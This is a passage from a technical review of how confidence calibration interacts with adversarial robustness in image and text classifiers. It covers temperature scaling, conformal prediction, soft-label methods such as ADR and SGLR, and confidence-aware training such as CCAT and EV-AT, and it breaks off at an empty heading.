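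Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that some models looked robust only because of the scale of their logits. They therefore fitted a temperature T on attacked validation data, choosing the value at which an attack succeeded most often rather than trying to improve calibration.

### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

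Raina and colleagues studied text classifiers. An attack on text changes words or characters and searches for useful changes by checking how they affect the model's probabilities. If the model's confidence stays near 100% whatever the change, or near its minimum (50% with two classes), the probabilities provide little information about which changes are useful.

Their main example is DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to label film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. It was 89% accurate on clean reviews. They then used temperature scaling to make one version with a mean confidence of 99.98% and another with a mean confidence barely above 50%. All three versions give the same label to every possible text, so they are equally robust. Their measured accuracy under four standard attacks was nevertheless very different:

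| Model | Scale used in the attack search | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident version | unchanged | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident version | T fitted on clean text | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Underconfident version | unchanged | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident version | T fitted on clean text | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
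| Underconfident version | T chosen for attack success | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | unchanged | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT | T fitted on clean text | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The tester rescales the logits only while searching for adversarial texts, then gives those texts to the unmodified model. For the overconfident version of the model, this removes almost all of an apparent gain of up to threefold.

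The last two rows show that the illusion can arise by accident. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training designed to choose better directions for the weight updates. Its implementation also rescales every gradient to the same length, and this step caused the extreme confidence. When Raina and colleagues removed it, mean confidence on clean reviews fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, while accuracy hardly changed. Adding the step to ordinary training also produced an extremely confident model.

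Underconfidence produced a smaller illusion than overconfidence, but one that was harder to remove. Fitting a temperature on clean text did not help, and only the temperature chosen for attack success brought accuracy back to roughly the original level. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble finding the right temperature when it lies between 0 and 1. This is plausible because the overconfident and underconfident versions differ only in scale, so a perfect fit would turn both into the same calibrated model, and the fitting must be what failed.

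### Can a higher training temperature bring real gains?

Raina and colleagues also trained models at a temperature of 200, then fitted a temperature on clean text and tested the models at their ordinary scale. The comparison model used the same gradient normalisation but a training temperature of 1.

| Training temperature | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
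| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

These gains remain after the rescaling that exposed the illusion, though clean accuracy falls by about one percentage point. Adding a high temperature to existing forms of adversarial training also helped, as long as the test attack was not the one used in training. For models trained on DeepWordBug examples, the high temperature lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug from 37.4% to 36.4%.

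They attribute the gains to the larger gaps between logits that a high training temperature encourages. But rescaling can enlarge these gaps without making a model any more robust, so the training must also have made the gaps less sensitive to changes in the text, relative to their size.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained at high temperatures have "enormous robustness" to untargeted gradient-based attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong label. Large logits can make such attacks fail, so the result needs support from tests that do not depend on the logits' scale.

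### How image tests guard against the illusion

Large logits can disable PGD in the same way. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found a cross-entropy gradient of zero for almost every pixel value. AutoAttack's scale-invariant loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to increase the loss, which is positive when the answer is wrong. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all the logits are multiplied by 100. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that FAB, another component of AutoAttack, also gives the same result at every scale.

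These components only partly protect the test if the cross-entropy attack fails, because a defence can disrupt gradients in other ways. The ratio needs at least three classes, or four in AutoAttack's targeted version, so it could not have been used to test the film-review classifiers, which have only two.

The scale of the logits can still distort robustness tests that rely on PGD alone. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, examined GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near a decision boundary. Its reported accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.8% on CIFAR-10, against 46.7% for plain adversarial training. When Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 inside the attack, GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on the plain model, whose accuracy rose to 52.6%.

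GAIRAT's logits were apparently too small. Small logits spread the weight of the cross-entropy gradient almost evenly over the wrong classes, though they do not remove the gradient. PGD's steps then do too little to raise the logit of the wrong class that is closest to overtaking the correct one. The model trained with plain adversarial training was most vulnerable at its normal logit scale, so a robust model's usual underconfidence does not necessarily inflate its PGD results.

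### Prediction sets instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction avoids the need for accurate probabilities by returning a set of labels. It promises coverage: the set contains the correct label at least a chosen share of the time, often 90%. The usual procedure has a step called "calibration", but the word has a different meaning there. It refers to choosing a threshold on held-out data and not to matching confidence with accuracy. In the version that Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, use, it works as follows:

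1. For each held-out image, compute a score of 1 minus the probability on the correct label.
2. Find the threshold Q that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
3. For a new image, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − Q.

If Q is 0.8, for example, the set contains every label with a probability of 0.2 or more. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, if the held-out and test images come from the same distribution. A poor model returns larger sets. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), coverage on clean CIFAR-100 images stays near 90% across training methods, while the average set size ranges from about 8 to 74 labels.

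Adversarial training makes the prediction sets much smaller under attack. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that standard models' sets averaged 1.03 labels on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on clean CIFAR-100 images, but included nearly all the classes under a 100-step PGD attack. The table gives average set sizes for adversarially trained ResNet-50 models under AutoAttack, with coverage between 92% and 95%. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images.

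| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets even though they improve robust accuracy. Their figures support this for MART on all four datasets, but for TRADES only on the bird images. Set size also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, the average set for plain adversarial training has about 14 labels under AutoAttack and 24 under 100-step PGD.

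Liu and colleagues also shrank the sets by changing the training. They gave more weight to images whose correct label ranked high but not first, which reduced the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 14.29 to 11.61. The models' ordinary accuracy fell, because this training favours getting the correct label into a small set over ranking it first.

### What if the attack is stronger or weaker than expected?

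Liu and colleagues attacked the held-out images the same way as the test images, and acknowledge that this assumes a known attack. Qian and Xing varied the two attacks separately. They trained vision transformers and ResNets on four image datasets, using a single-step ℓ∞ attack throughout. The table shows their results for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 90% and held-out images attacked at 8/255.

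| Training budget | Coverage, test at 2/255 | Coverage, test at 8/255 | Coverage, test at 14/255 | Average set size, test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

When the held-out and test attacks match, coverage is close to 90% in every row, and adversarial training makes the sets much smaller. Small mismatches have little effect on coverage. For the model trained at 4/255, coverage stays between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. Attacking the held-out images at 16/255 shifts that range to 14/255 through 20/255. An engineer can therefore prepare for a range of attack strengths, but has to guess roughly how strong the attacks will be.

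Coverage for the models trained at 12/255 and 16/255 strangely drops to about 70% under the weakest attack, which should be the easiest to withstand. Their prediction sets are also suspiciously small. When the held-out and test images are both attacked at 16/255, the model trained at 12/255 averages 1.03 labels per set at 90% coverage. That requires its top answer to be right at least 77% of the time, whereas the robust CIFAR-10 models that Sournac and colleagues tested were right on only about half of images attacked at 8/255.

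A likely explanation is that these networks learned to recognise the pattern left by the single-step attack, which is a known failure of single-step adversarial training. Such networks usually have little resistance to multi-step attacks, so the average of 2.54 labels that Liu and colleagues measured under AutoAttack is a more realistic guide to what adversarial training can achieve on CIFAR-10.

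## Do softer training labels restore calibration?

Softer training labels can greatly reduce overconfidence under attack, but they do not correct underconfidence on clean images and probably make it worse. A soft label gives most of the probability to the correct class and some to the others, so a network no longer lowers its loss by becoming completely certain. The evidence on calibration is limited because several of the main studies claim that soft labels improve calibration but measure accuracy or entropy instead.

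### Label smoothing

The simplest method, label smoothing, takes a fixed share r of the probability from the one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

soft label = (1 − r) · one-hot label + r / K

With ten classes and r = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. The loss is lowest when the network reports exactly these probabilities. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the loss in terms of the margins Mᵢ, the correct logit minus each of the other logits:

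loss = (r / K) · Σᵢ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ))

The logarithm is the ordinary loss for a one-hot label, and it keeps falling as the margins grow, while the sum of margins increases. With r = 0.2 and ten classes, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.7.

This limit makes memorised images less harmful, but it lowers confidence everywhere. If the best confidence for some kind of input is p with one-hot labels, it is (1 − r)p + r/K with smoothed ones. The robust model in the earlier example has 87% accuracy on clean images and a mean confidence of 0.66, so it is underconfident by 0.21. If smoothing with r = 0.2 shifts its clean confidence by the same rule, the mean drops to about 0.55 and the gap grows to 0.32.

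*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested label smoothing at levels from 0.1 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% without smoothing to 49.2% at a level of 0.3, then fell to 48.8% at 0.4. A WideResNet did best at 0.2, where its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.0%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They suggest the gain comes from calibrating the network's confidence, but they measured only accuracy.

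Even the small gain in robustness is not guaranteed. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), smoothing reduced robust accuracy when applied only to extra training images that another classifier had labelled. Some of those labels are wrong, so one might have expected smoothing to help most there.

### Robustness that disappears under better attacks

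Label smoothing once looked like a cheap substitute for adversarial training. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, combined such methods with random noise and reported robustness that often exceeded that of adversarial training, without using any adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues then tested a WideResNet with ordinary training and very strong smoothing (r = 0.9) on CIFAR-10:

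| Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, 100 steps | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 56.9% | 51.2% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 94.7% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 6.9% | 0.15% |

Auto-PGD is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and ODI restarts PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points. Both found mistakes that ordinary PGD had missed. Even without these attacks, there was one warning sign, because the smoothed network made more mistakes under a crude one-step attack than under 20 steps of PGD.

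Small logits explain only part of the smoothed network's apparent robustness. When Fu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in PGD with the margin between the two leading logits, the network still had 74.1% accuracy. Rescaling the logits inside the attack exposed the false robustness of the text classifiers, but it probably would not have been enough here, because the direction of the margin attack doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. New starting points helped the attack most, which suggests that gradients close to the original image were misleading.

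The gains that Pang and colleagues found are more credible because they used much milder smoothing, trained on attacked images and tested with AutoAttack. They still advise careful testing whenever a defence includes label smoothing.

### More smoothing for images that are easy to attack

Uniform smoothing softens the labels of clear and ambiguous photographs by the same amount. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a better way to decide which labels to soften. Using networks with ordinary training, they measured the smallest ℓ2 change to each test image that altered the prediction, then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups.

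The networks were generally worst calibrated on images that could be attacked with only a small alteration. They were too confident about these images, which lie close to a decision boundary. ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. The pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also held on ImageNet, except that the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

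Their training method, AR-AdaLS, uses the same grouping:

1. Sort the training images and the validation images into ten groups each, by how large an alteration it takes to change the prediction.
2. Start with one-hot labels and train on the clean images for one epoch.
3. In each validation group, subtract accuracy from mean confidence.
4. Update the probability q that the labels in the matching training group give to the correct class, and spread the rest evenly over the other classes:

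q ← q − α · (confidence − accuracy)

5. Keep q between 1/K and 1, and repeat from step 2.

For example, if a group's confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.80, an update rate α of 0.1 lowers q by 0.01. Labels barely change for groups that are already well calibrated.

The table gives ECE for this method and three alternatives. AdaLS uses the same update rule but puts all images in one group. The clean results come from WideResNets. The results on corrupted images come from a ResNet-29 for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet-C.

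| Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Uniform smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| AdaLS | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

Most of the advantage over uniform smoothing comes from grouping, since AdaLS does little better than a well-chosen fixed level of smoothing. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the benefit over temperature scaling is small, because that simpler method alone lowers the ECE of the network trained on one-hot labels to 0.008.

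Qin and colleagues use attacks only to sort the images and never train their network on attacked ones, so these results don't show that adversarial training improves calibration. Their comparison does include one method that trains on attacked images, confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Its ECE was 0.024 on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, and 0.080 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than with ordinary training. The ECE figures cover only clean and corrupted images, so they don't show how AR-AdaLS would behave under attack.

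### Labels from an averaged copy of the network

Soft labels can also indicate which mistakes are reasonable. A blurry cat looks more like a dog than like a truck, but label smoothing gives "dog" and "truck" the same probability. Valdenegro-Toro notes that disagreement among several human annotators can provide better labels. The network itself is a cheaper source of them.

Wu and colleagues use the network in this way in Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), a method for adversarial training:

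1. Keep a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average. After each update, the copy keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the network in training.
2. Run the clean image through the copy and divide its logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, τ falls gradually from 2.5 to 2, so the copy's probabilities are flattest early on, when it knows least.
3. Mix these probabilities with the one-hot label:

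soft label = λ · copy's probabilities + (1 − λ) · one-hot label

4. Raise λ gradually from 0.7 to 0.95, so that the copy has more influence as it improves.
5. If the copy's top class is wrong, lower λ for that image by the difference between the copy's probabilities for its top class and for the correct class.
6. Use the soft label in place of the one-hot label, both when PGD searches for an alteration and when the network learns from the result.

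The correction in step 5 ensures that the true class has the highest probability in the soft label. Suppose the copy gives a cat image 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". With λ at 0.95, the soft label would be 0.475 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat". The correction lowers λ to 0.85, which changes the label to 0.425 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat".

ADR reduces robust overfitting but does not eliminate it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raises AutoAttack accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last checkpoint and from 48.81% to 50.38% at the most robust checkpoint. Clean accuracy at the last checkpoint also rises, from 83.77% to 85.08%. Training takes slightly longer, at 83 seconds per epoch instead of 81.

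Wu and colleagues also describe the results as well calibrated, but their evidence is a set of entropy histograms showing that the network tends to be less certain when it is wrong. This tendency helps rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct, but it doesn't establish that confidence matches accuracy.

ADR's settings suggest that it lowers confidence considerably. Suppose the copy gives the correct class 0.90 and splits the rest evenly over the other nine. A temperature of 2 turns the 0.90 into 0.50, and mixing in 5% of the one-hot label raises it only to 0.525, so the network learns from a label much less confident than the copy's prediction. In a comparison of loss computed with one-hot labels, ADR networks had a higher average loss than networks from plain adversarial training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the softened labels. Lower confidence may improve calibration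 under attack, but good calibration on clean images usually requires higher confidence.

### Labels from the network's past predictions

Yu and colleagues average predictions instead of weights. Since the network grows overconfident late in training, its earlier predictions can serve as a brake. Their method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), first blends the network's predictions p on the clean image x and its attacked version x′, then adds the blend to a running average q:

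qₜ = α · qₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · [λ · p(x) + (1 − λ) · p(x′)]

The training label mixes this average with the one-hot label:

soft label = r · qₜ + (1 − r) · one-hot label

A larger α gives past predictions more weight, and a larger r makes the label softer. Yu and colleagues compared SGLR with uniform smoothing at r = 0.2 and with temporal ensembling, an earlier method that also uses averaged predictions. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training.

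| Labels | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 47.7% | 40.2% | 82.4% |
| Uniform smoothing | 48.4% | 44.6% | 84.3% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 82.8% |
| SGLR | 51.2% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

Uniform smoothing helps much more at the last checkpoint than at the best one, which fits the idea that it limits the damage from memorisation. Labels based on the network's own predictions do better at both, though SGLR is only slightly ahead of temporal ensembling. Too much softening can reduce accuracy. In a separate test, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 cut clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%.

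Unlike the studies of ADR and of smoothing in adversarial training, this one includes calibration errors under attack:

| Attack | Checkpoint | ECE, one-hot labels | ECE, SGLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | most robust | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| PGD, 10 steps | last | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack | most robust | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Square Attack | last | 0.39 | 0.22 |

At the last checkpoint, SGLR removes about three quarters of the calibration error (ECE) under PGD and almost half of it under Square Attack. But most engineers would stop training early, at the most robust checkpoint, where SGLR lowers ECE by 0.07 under PGD and raises it by 0.13 under Square Attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is "still not well-calibrated".

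The difference in ECE between the two attacks suggests that the network is overconfident when trained with one-hot labels and underconfident when trained with SGLR. Square Attack is usually weaker than PGD against robust networks, so accuracy should be higher under it, which would reduce overconfidence and increase underconfidence. With one-hot labels, ECE is lower under Square Attack than under PGD, as expected of an overconfident network. With SGLR, ECE is about twice as high under Square Attack as under PGD, as expected of an underconfident one. This is only the likelier reading, because ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

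If this is right, SGLR has replaced overconfidence under attack with underconfidence. The underconfidence would be worse on clean images, where the network is correct 83% of the time. The table of calibration errors covers only attacked images, so it can't confirm this.

### When the soft labels are too confident

Soft labels help only if they are actually soft. One test of this is knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network on the predictions of a larger "teacher". Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students with different robust teachers on CIFAR-10. A teacher with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%.

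The stronger teacher gave very confident predictions even on images altered to fool the student, and its student overfitted. To test whether confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung took a teacher that had caused less overfitting and raised its confidence by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into its predictions. The student's predictions under attack then varied steadily more from one training sample to another, and robust overfitting increased along with this variation.

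Their later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), traces the problem to particular images. Sixty ResNet-18 networks all misclassified the same 5,217 of 50,000 training images under attack, even at each network's most robust checkpoint. The number was 1,559 for a larger WideResNet, so most of these images are too hard for the small network rather than mislabelled. When a teacher is confident about an image that the student can't learn robustly, the student can match the label only by memorising irrelevant details. A teacher that is unsure about such images removes the incentive to memorise such details.

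Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust checkpoint reduced its student's overfitting, while one saved at the end of training increased it. This matters for ADR and SGLR because both use the network as its own teacher. If the network has already overfitted, its labels would therefore pass on its overconfidence.

Lee and Chung wrote in 2025 that the better teachers' outputs suggest "a more calibrated uncertainty", but they inferred this from entropy. A high-entropy teacher may instead be underconfident, and that could still make it a good teacher. Wei and colleagues also pointed out in 2025 that there is no settled account of why soft labels work in adversarial training.

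### Why soft labels cannot raise confidence on clean images

A one-hot label sets the target confidence at 100%, so softening it can only lower the target. This suits a network that has memorised its training images and is overconfident under attack, but not one that is underconfident on clean images because it learned from harder, attacked ones.

AR-AdaLS has the same limit, although its update rule can raise or lower q. If a network is underconfident in every group, the rule raises q only as far as 1, which restores the one-hot labels. *FedLAS* (2026) proposes smoothing that adapts to each image in both directions and reports better calibration, but not for adversarially trained networks.

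Temperature scaling with a T below 1 raises confidence on clean images, and soft labels might make it more useful. A single temperature can't correct underconfidence on some images and overconfidence on others at once. But if soft labels leave a network underconfident on both clean and attacked images, a T below 1 improves calibration on both, though the best value may still differ between them.

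## Do training objectives that act on confidence directly do better?

Training objectives that act on confidence directly can help a system decide when not to answer, but there is little evidence that they improve calibration. Some aim to lower the network's confidence on attacked images so that a confidence threshold rejects them. Others aim to keep confidence stable so that a small alteration can't produce a confident mistake.

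### Making the network unsure about attacked images

Plain adversarial training asks for full confidence in the original label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that a network can't extend this confidence sensibly beyond the budget, and that attackers often find adversarial examples just outside it. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original:

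1. Attack half of the images in each batch and leave the other half clean.
2. For each attacked image, search within the budget for the alteration δ that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability. (The usual attack lowers the probability of the correct class instead.)
3. Give the attacked image a soft label that depends on the size of the alteration:

soft label = λ · one-hot label + (1 − λ) / K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

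4. Train on both halves with the cross-entropy loss.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the label softens very quickly as the alteration grows. With ten classes, the correct class gets a probability of 0.64 when the alteration uses 5% of the budget, 0.41 at 10%, and almost exactly 0.10 at 50%.

CCAT can also protect clean accuracy. Suppose two images with different labels lie exactly ε apart, so the regions of allowed perturbations around them overlap. Plain adversarial training trains for full confidence in both labels in the overlap, so its best classifier gets the rarer image wrong. CCAT trains for low confidence there, so its best classifier gets both images right.

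*Calibrated Adversarial Training*, by Huang and colleagues (2021), has a similar name but concerns alterations that change an image's true label, not confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

To test CCAT, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images a network classifies correctly, then measured the error rate among the images that passed it. They combined up to seven attacks with many restarts and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. All the networks in the table trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) for pixel values between 0 and 1. "AT" is plain adversarial training with half of each batch left clean.

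| Attack | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT | House numbers, AT | House numbers, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes), 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| ℓ0 (number of changed pixels), 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |

CCAT did much better against attacks in the other norms, although it was never trained on them. Without rejection, it misclassified 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for AT. When the attacker started from random noise and tried to alter it to get a confident prediction, CCAT rejected every image, while AT accepted at least 72.5% of them on CIFAR-10.

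On the house-number images, the most successful single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% for CCAT, while all runs combined produced 39.1%. For AT, the two figures were close, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But the gap should also have raised doubts, because it could mean that individual attacks were getting stuck, in which case a better search would find more errors.

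### Stronger attacks on CCAT

Stronger attacks found more errors. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, 2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and set thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, 51.7% of the predictions that CCAT accepted were correct, compared with 57.6% for TRADES. Under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, these figures fell to 34.2% for CCAT and 53.7% for TRADES.

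Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, designed attacks that search for wrong answers with high confidence. They counted a test image as a success if the network accepted the clean version and classified it correctly, and either rejected or correctly classified every altered version the attacks found. With the attack from the original CCAT paper, CCAT succeeded on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and 38.2% at 16/255. With the new, stronger attacks, these rates fell to 27.7% and 8.8%.

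The table compares CCAT with networks that were trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES and that reject low-confidence answers. In the last column, rejecting an image also counts as a failure if the image was altered by no more than 0.4/255.

| Method | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Success at 8/255, tiny changes must not cause rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 49.9% |
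| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, consistency check | 57.1% | 21.9% | 57.1% |

CCAT therefore loses its apparent advantage against larger ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but keeps it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.4, larger than the 0.3 used in training, CCAT succeeds on 75.5% of MNIST images, while AT and TRADES with confidence thresholds succeed on none. Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so their results don't show how well CCAT resists attacks in other norms.

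### The price of rejection

The last column of the table shows how much CCAT's robustness depends on being allowed to reject images. For every CIFAR-10 test image, a change of at most 0.4/255, less than one step on the usual scale of colour values, was enough for an attacker to either get a wrong answer accepted or force a rejection.

On the house-number data, CCAT rejected images when its confidence fell below about 0.6. With ten classes, the soft training label for the correct class drops below 0.6 once an alteration uses about 6% of the budget. A network that learned these labels perfectly would therefore reject almost every altered image, including those it could easily classify.

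Whether unnecessary rejections matter depends on the system. A service that passes doubtful pictures to a person can tolerate some. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to adjust the speed. In that setting, an attacker who can force rejections can cause harm.

Rejection doesn't have to be so sensitive. Suppose every image lies at least three quarters of the budget from the nearest decision boundary, and a system rejects only inputs within a quarter of the budget from the boundary. The system then answers correctly after any alteration of up to half the budget. A larger alteration within the budget may move the image across the boundary, but by at most a quarter of the budget, so the system rejects it.

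The consistency check in the table is based on this idea. Chen and colleagues run a short PGD search around each input image, within about 1.4/255, and reject the image if its predicted class changes. The network is trained with ordinary TRADES, so the best result in this comparison doesn't require a special objective for confidence. The check adds ten gradient steps per image.

### Predicting the probability of the correct class

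Pang and colleagues propose a less drastic approach, adding a second output to an adversarially trained network. The probability of the *correct* class would be much more useful than confidence for deciding which answers to reject. In their example, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.6% of images correctly under 10-step PGD. Rejecting low-confidence answers raised accuracy on the rest to 57.2%, while rejecting answers where the correct class had a low probability raised it to 88.8%.

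The correct class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the second output is used to estimate the probability the classifier gives that class. This output is a number A(x) between 0 and 1, and training pushes the product of A(x) and the confidence towards that probability. The best A(x) is 1 when the classifier's answer is right and smaller when it is wrong.

If A(x) were perfect, any wrong answer with confidence above 0.5 would get a corrected score below 0.5, because less than half of the probability would be left for the correct class. Right answers with confidence above 0.5 would keep their scores. Pang and colleagues prove that this separation still holds when A(x) has limited errors, if the confidence threshold is raised above 0.5.

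The improvement was small in practice. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy among accepted answers rose from 57.3% to 58.2% for plain adversarial training and from 57.6% to 58.5% for TRADES. With CCAT, it rose from 34.2% to 36.5% under the attack that targets each wrong class. Knowing the probability of the correct class would help a lot, but predicting it under attack is apparently almost as hard as classifying the image.

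### Keeping confidence stable under attack

Sournac and colleagues, whose benchmark compared existing methods as selective classifiers, propose Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT). It builds on evidential deep learning, which *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, eₖ ≥ 0, instead of a single set of probabilities. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

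αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  pₖ = αₖ / S

The averages pₖ are the class probabilities, and the strength S reflects the amount of evidence behind them. *probly* (2026) gives vacuity, the usual measure of missing evidence, as K / S. With three classes, parameters of 8, 1 and 1 and parameters of 80, 10 and 10 both give a confidence of 0.8, but the vacuity is 0.3 for the first set and 0.03 for the second.

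The loss on clean images has two parts:

L_EV = −log(α_y / S) + λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1) )

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy of the average probabilities, because averaging the probability of the correct class over a Dirichlet distribution gives α_y / S. The second part discourages evidence for wrong classes. In it, α̃ is α without the evidence for the correct class, and Dir(1) represents no evidence.

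A further term compares clean and attacked images. Sournac and colleagues take the logarithm of each parameter, ηₖ = log αₖ. These values behave like logits, since their softmax is exactly the set of average probabilities. Unlike ordinary logits, they also determine the strength, so adding the same constant to all of them changes S. The full objective is

minimise over θ: E[ L_EV(α, y) + β · D(η, η′) ]

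where η′ comes from the attacked image and D is the modified Kullback–Leibler penalty from IKL-AT. During training, PGD searches for the alteration that makes D as large as possible. The structure is that of TRADES, with evidence in place of ordinary logits.

Stability can limit the network's confidence in its mistakes, even though this objective doesn't directly reward low confidence on attacked images. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no ηₖ changes by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ρ). Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the network classifies the clean image correctly. If an attack changes the predicted class, the new class can be at most 1.22 times as probable as the correct one, so confidence in the mistake can't exceed 0.55. But training doesn't guarantee a small ρ for every image.

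### What EV-AT improves

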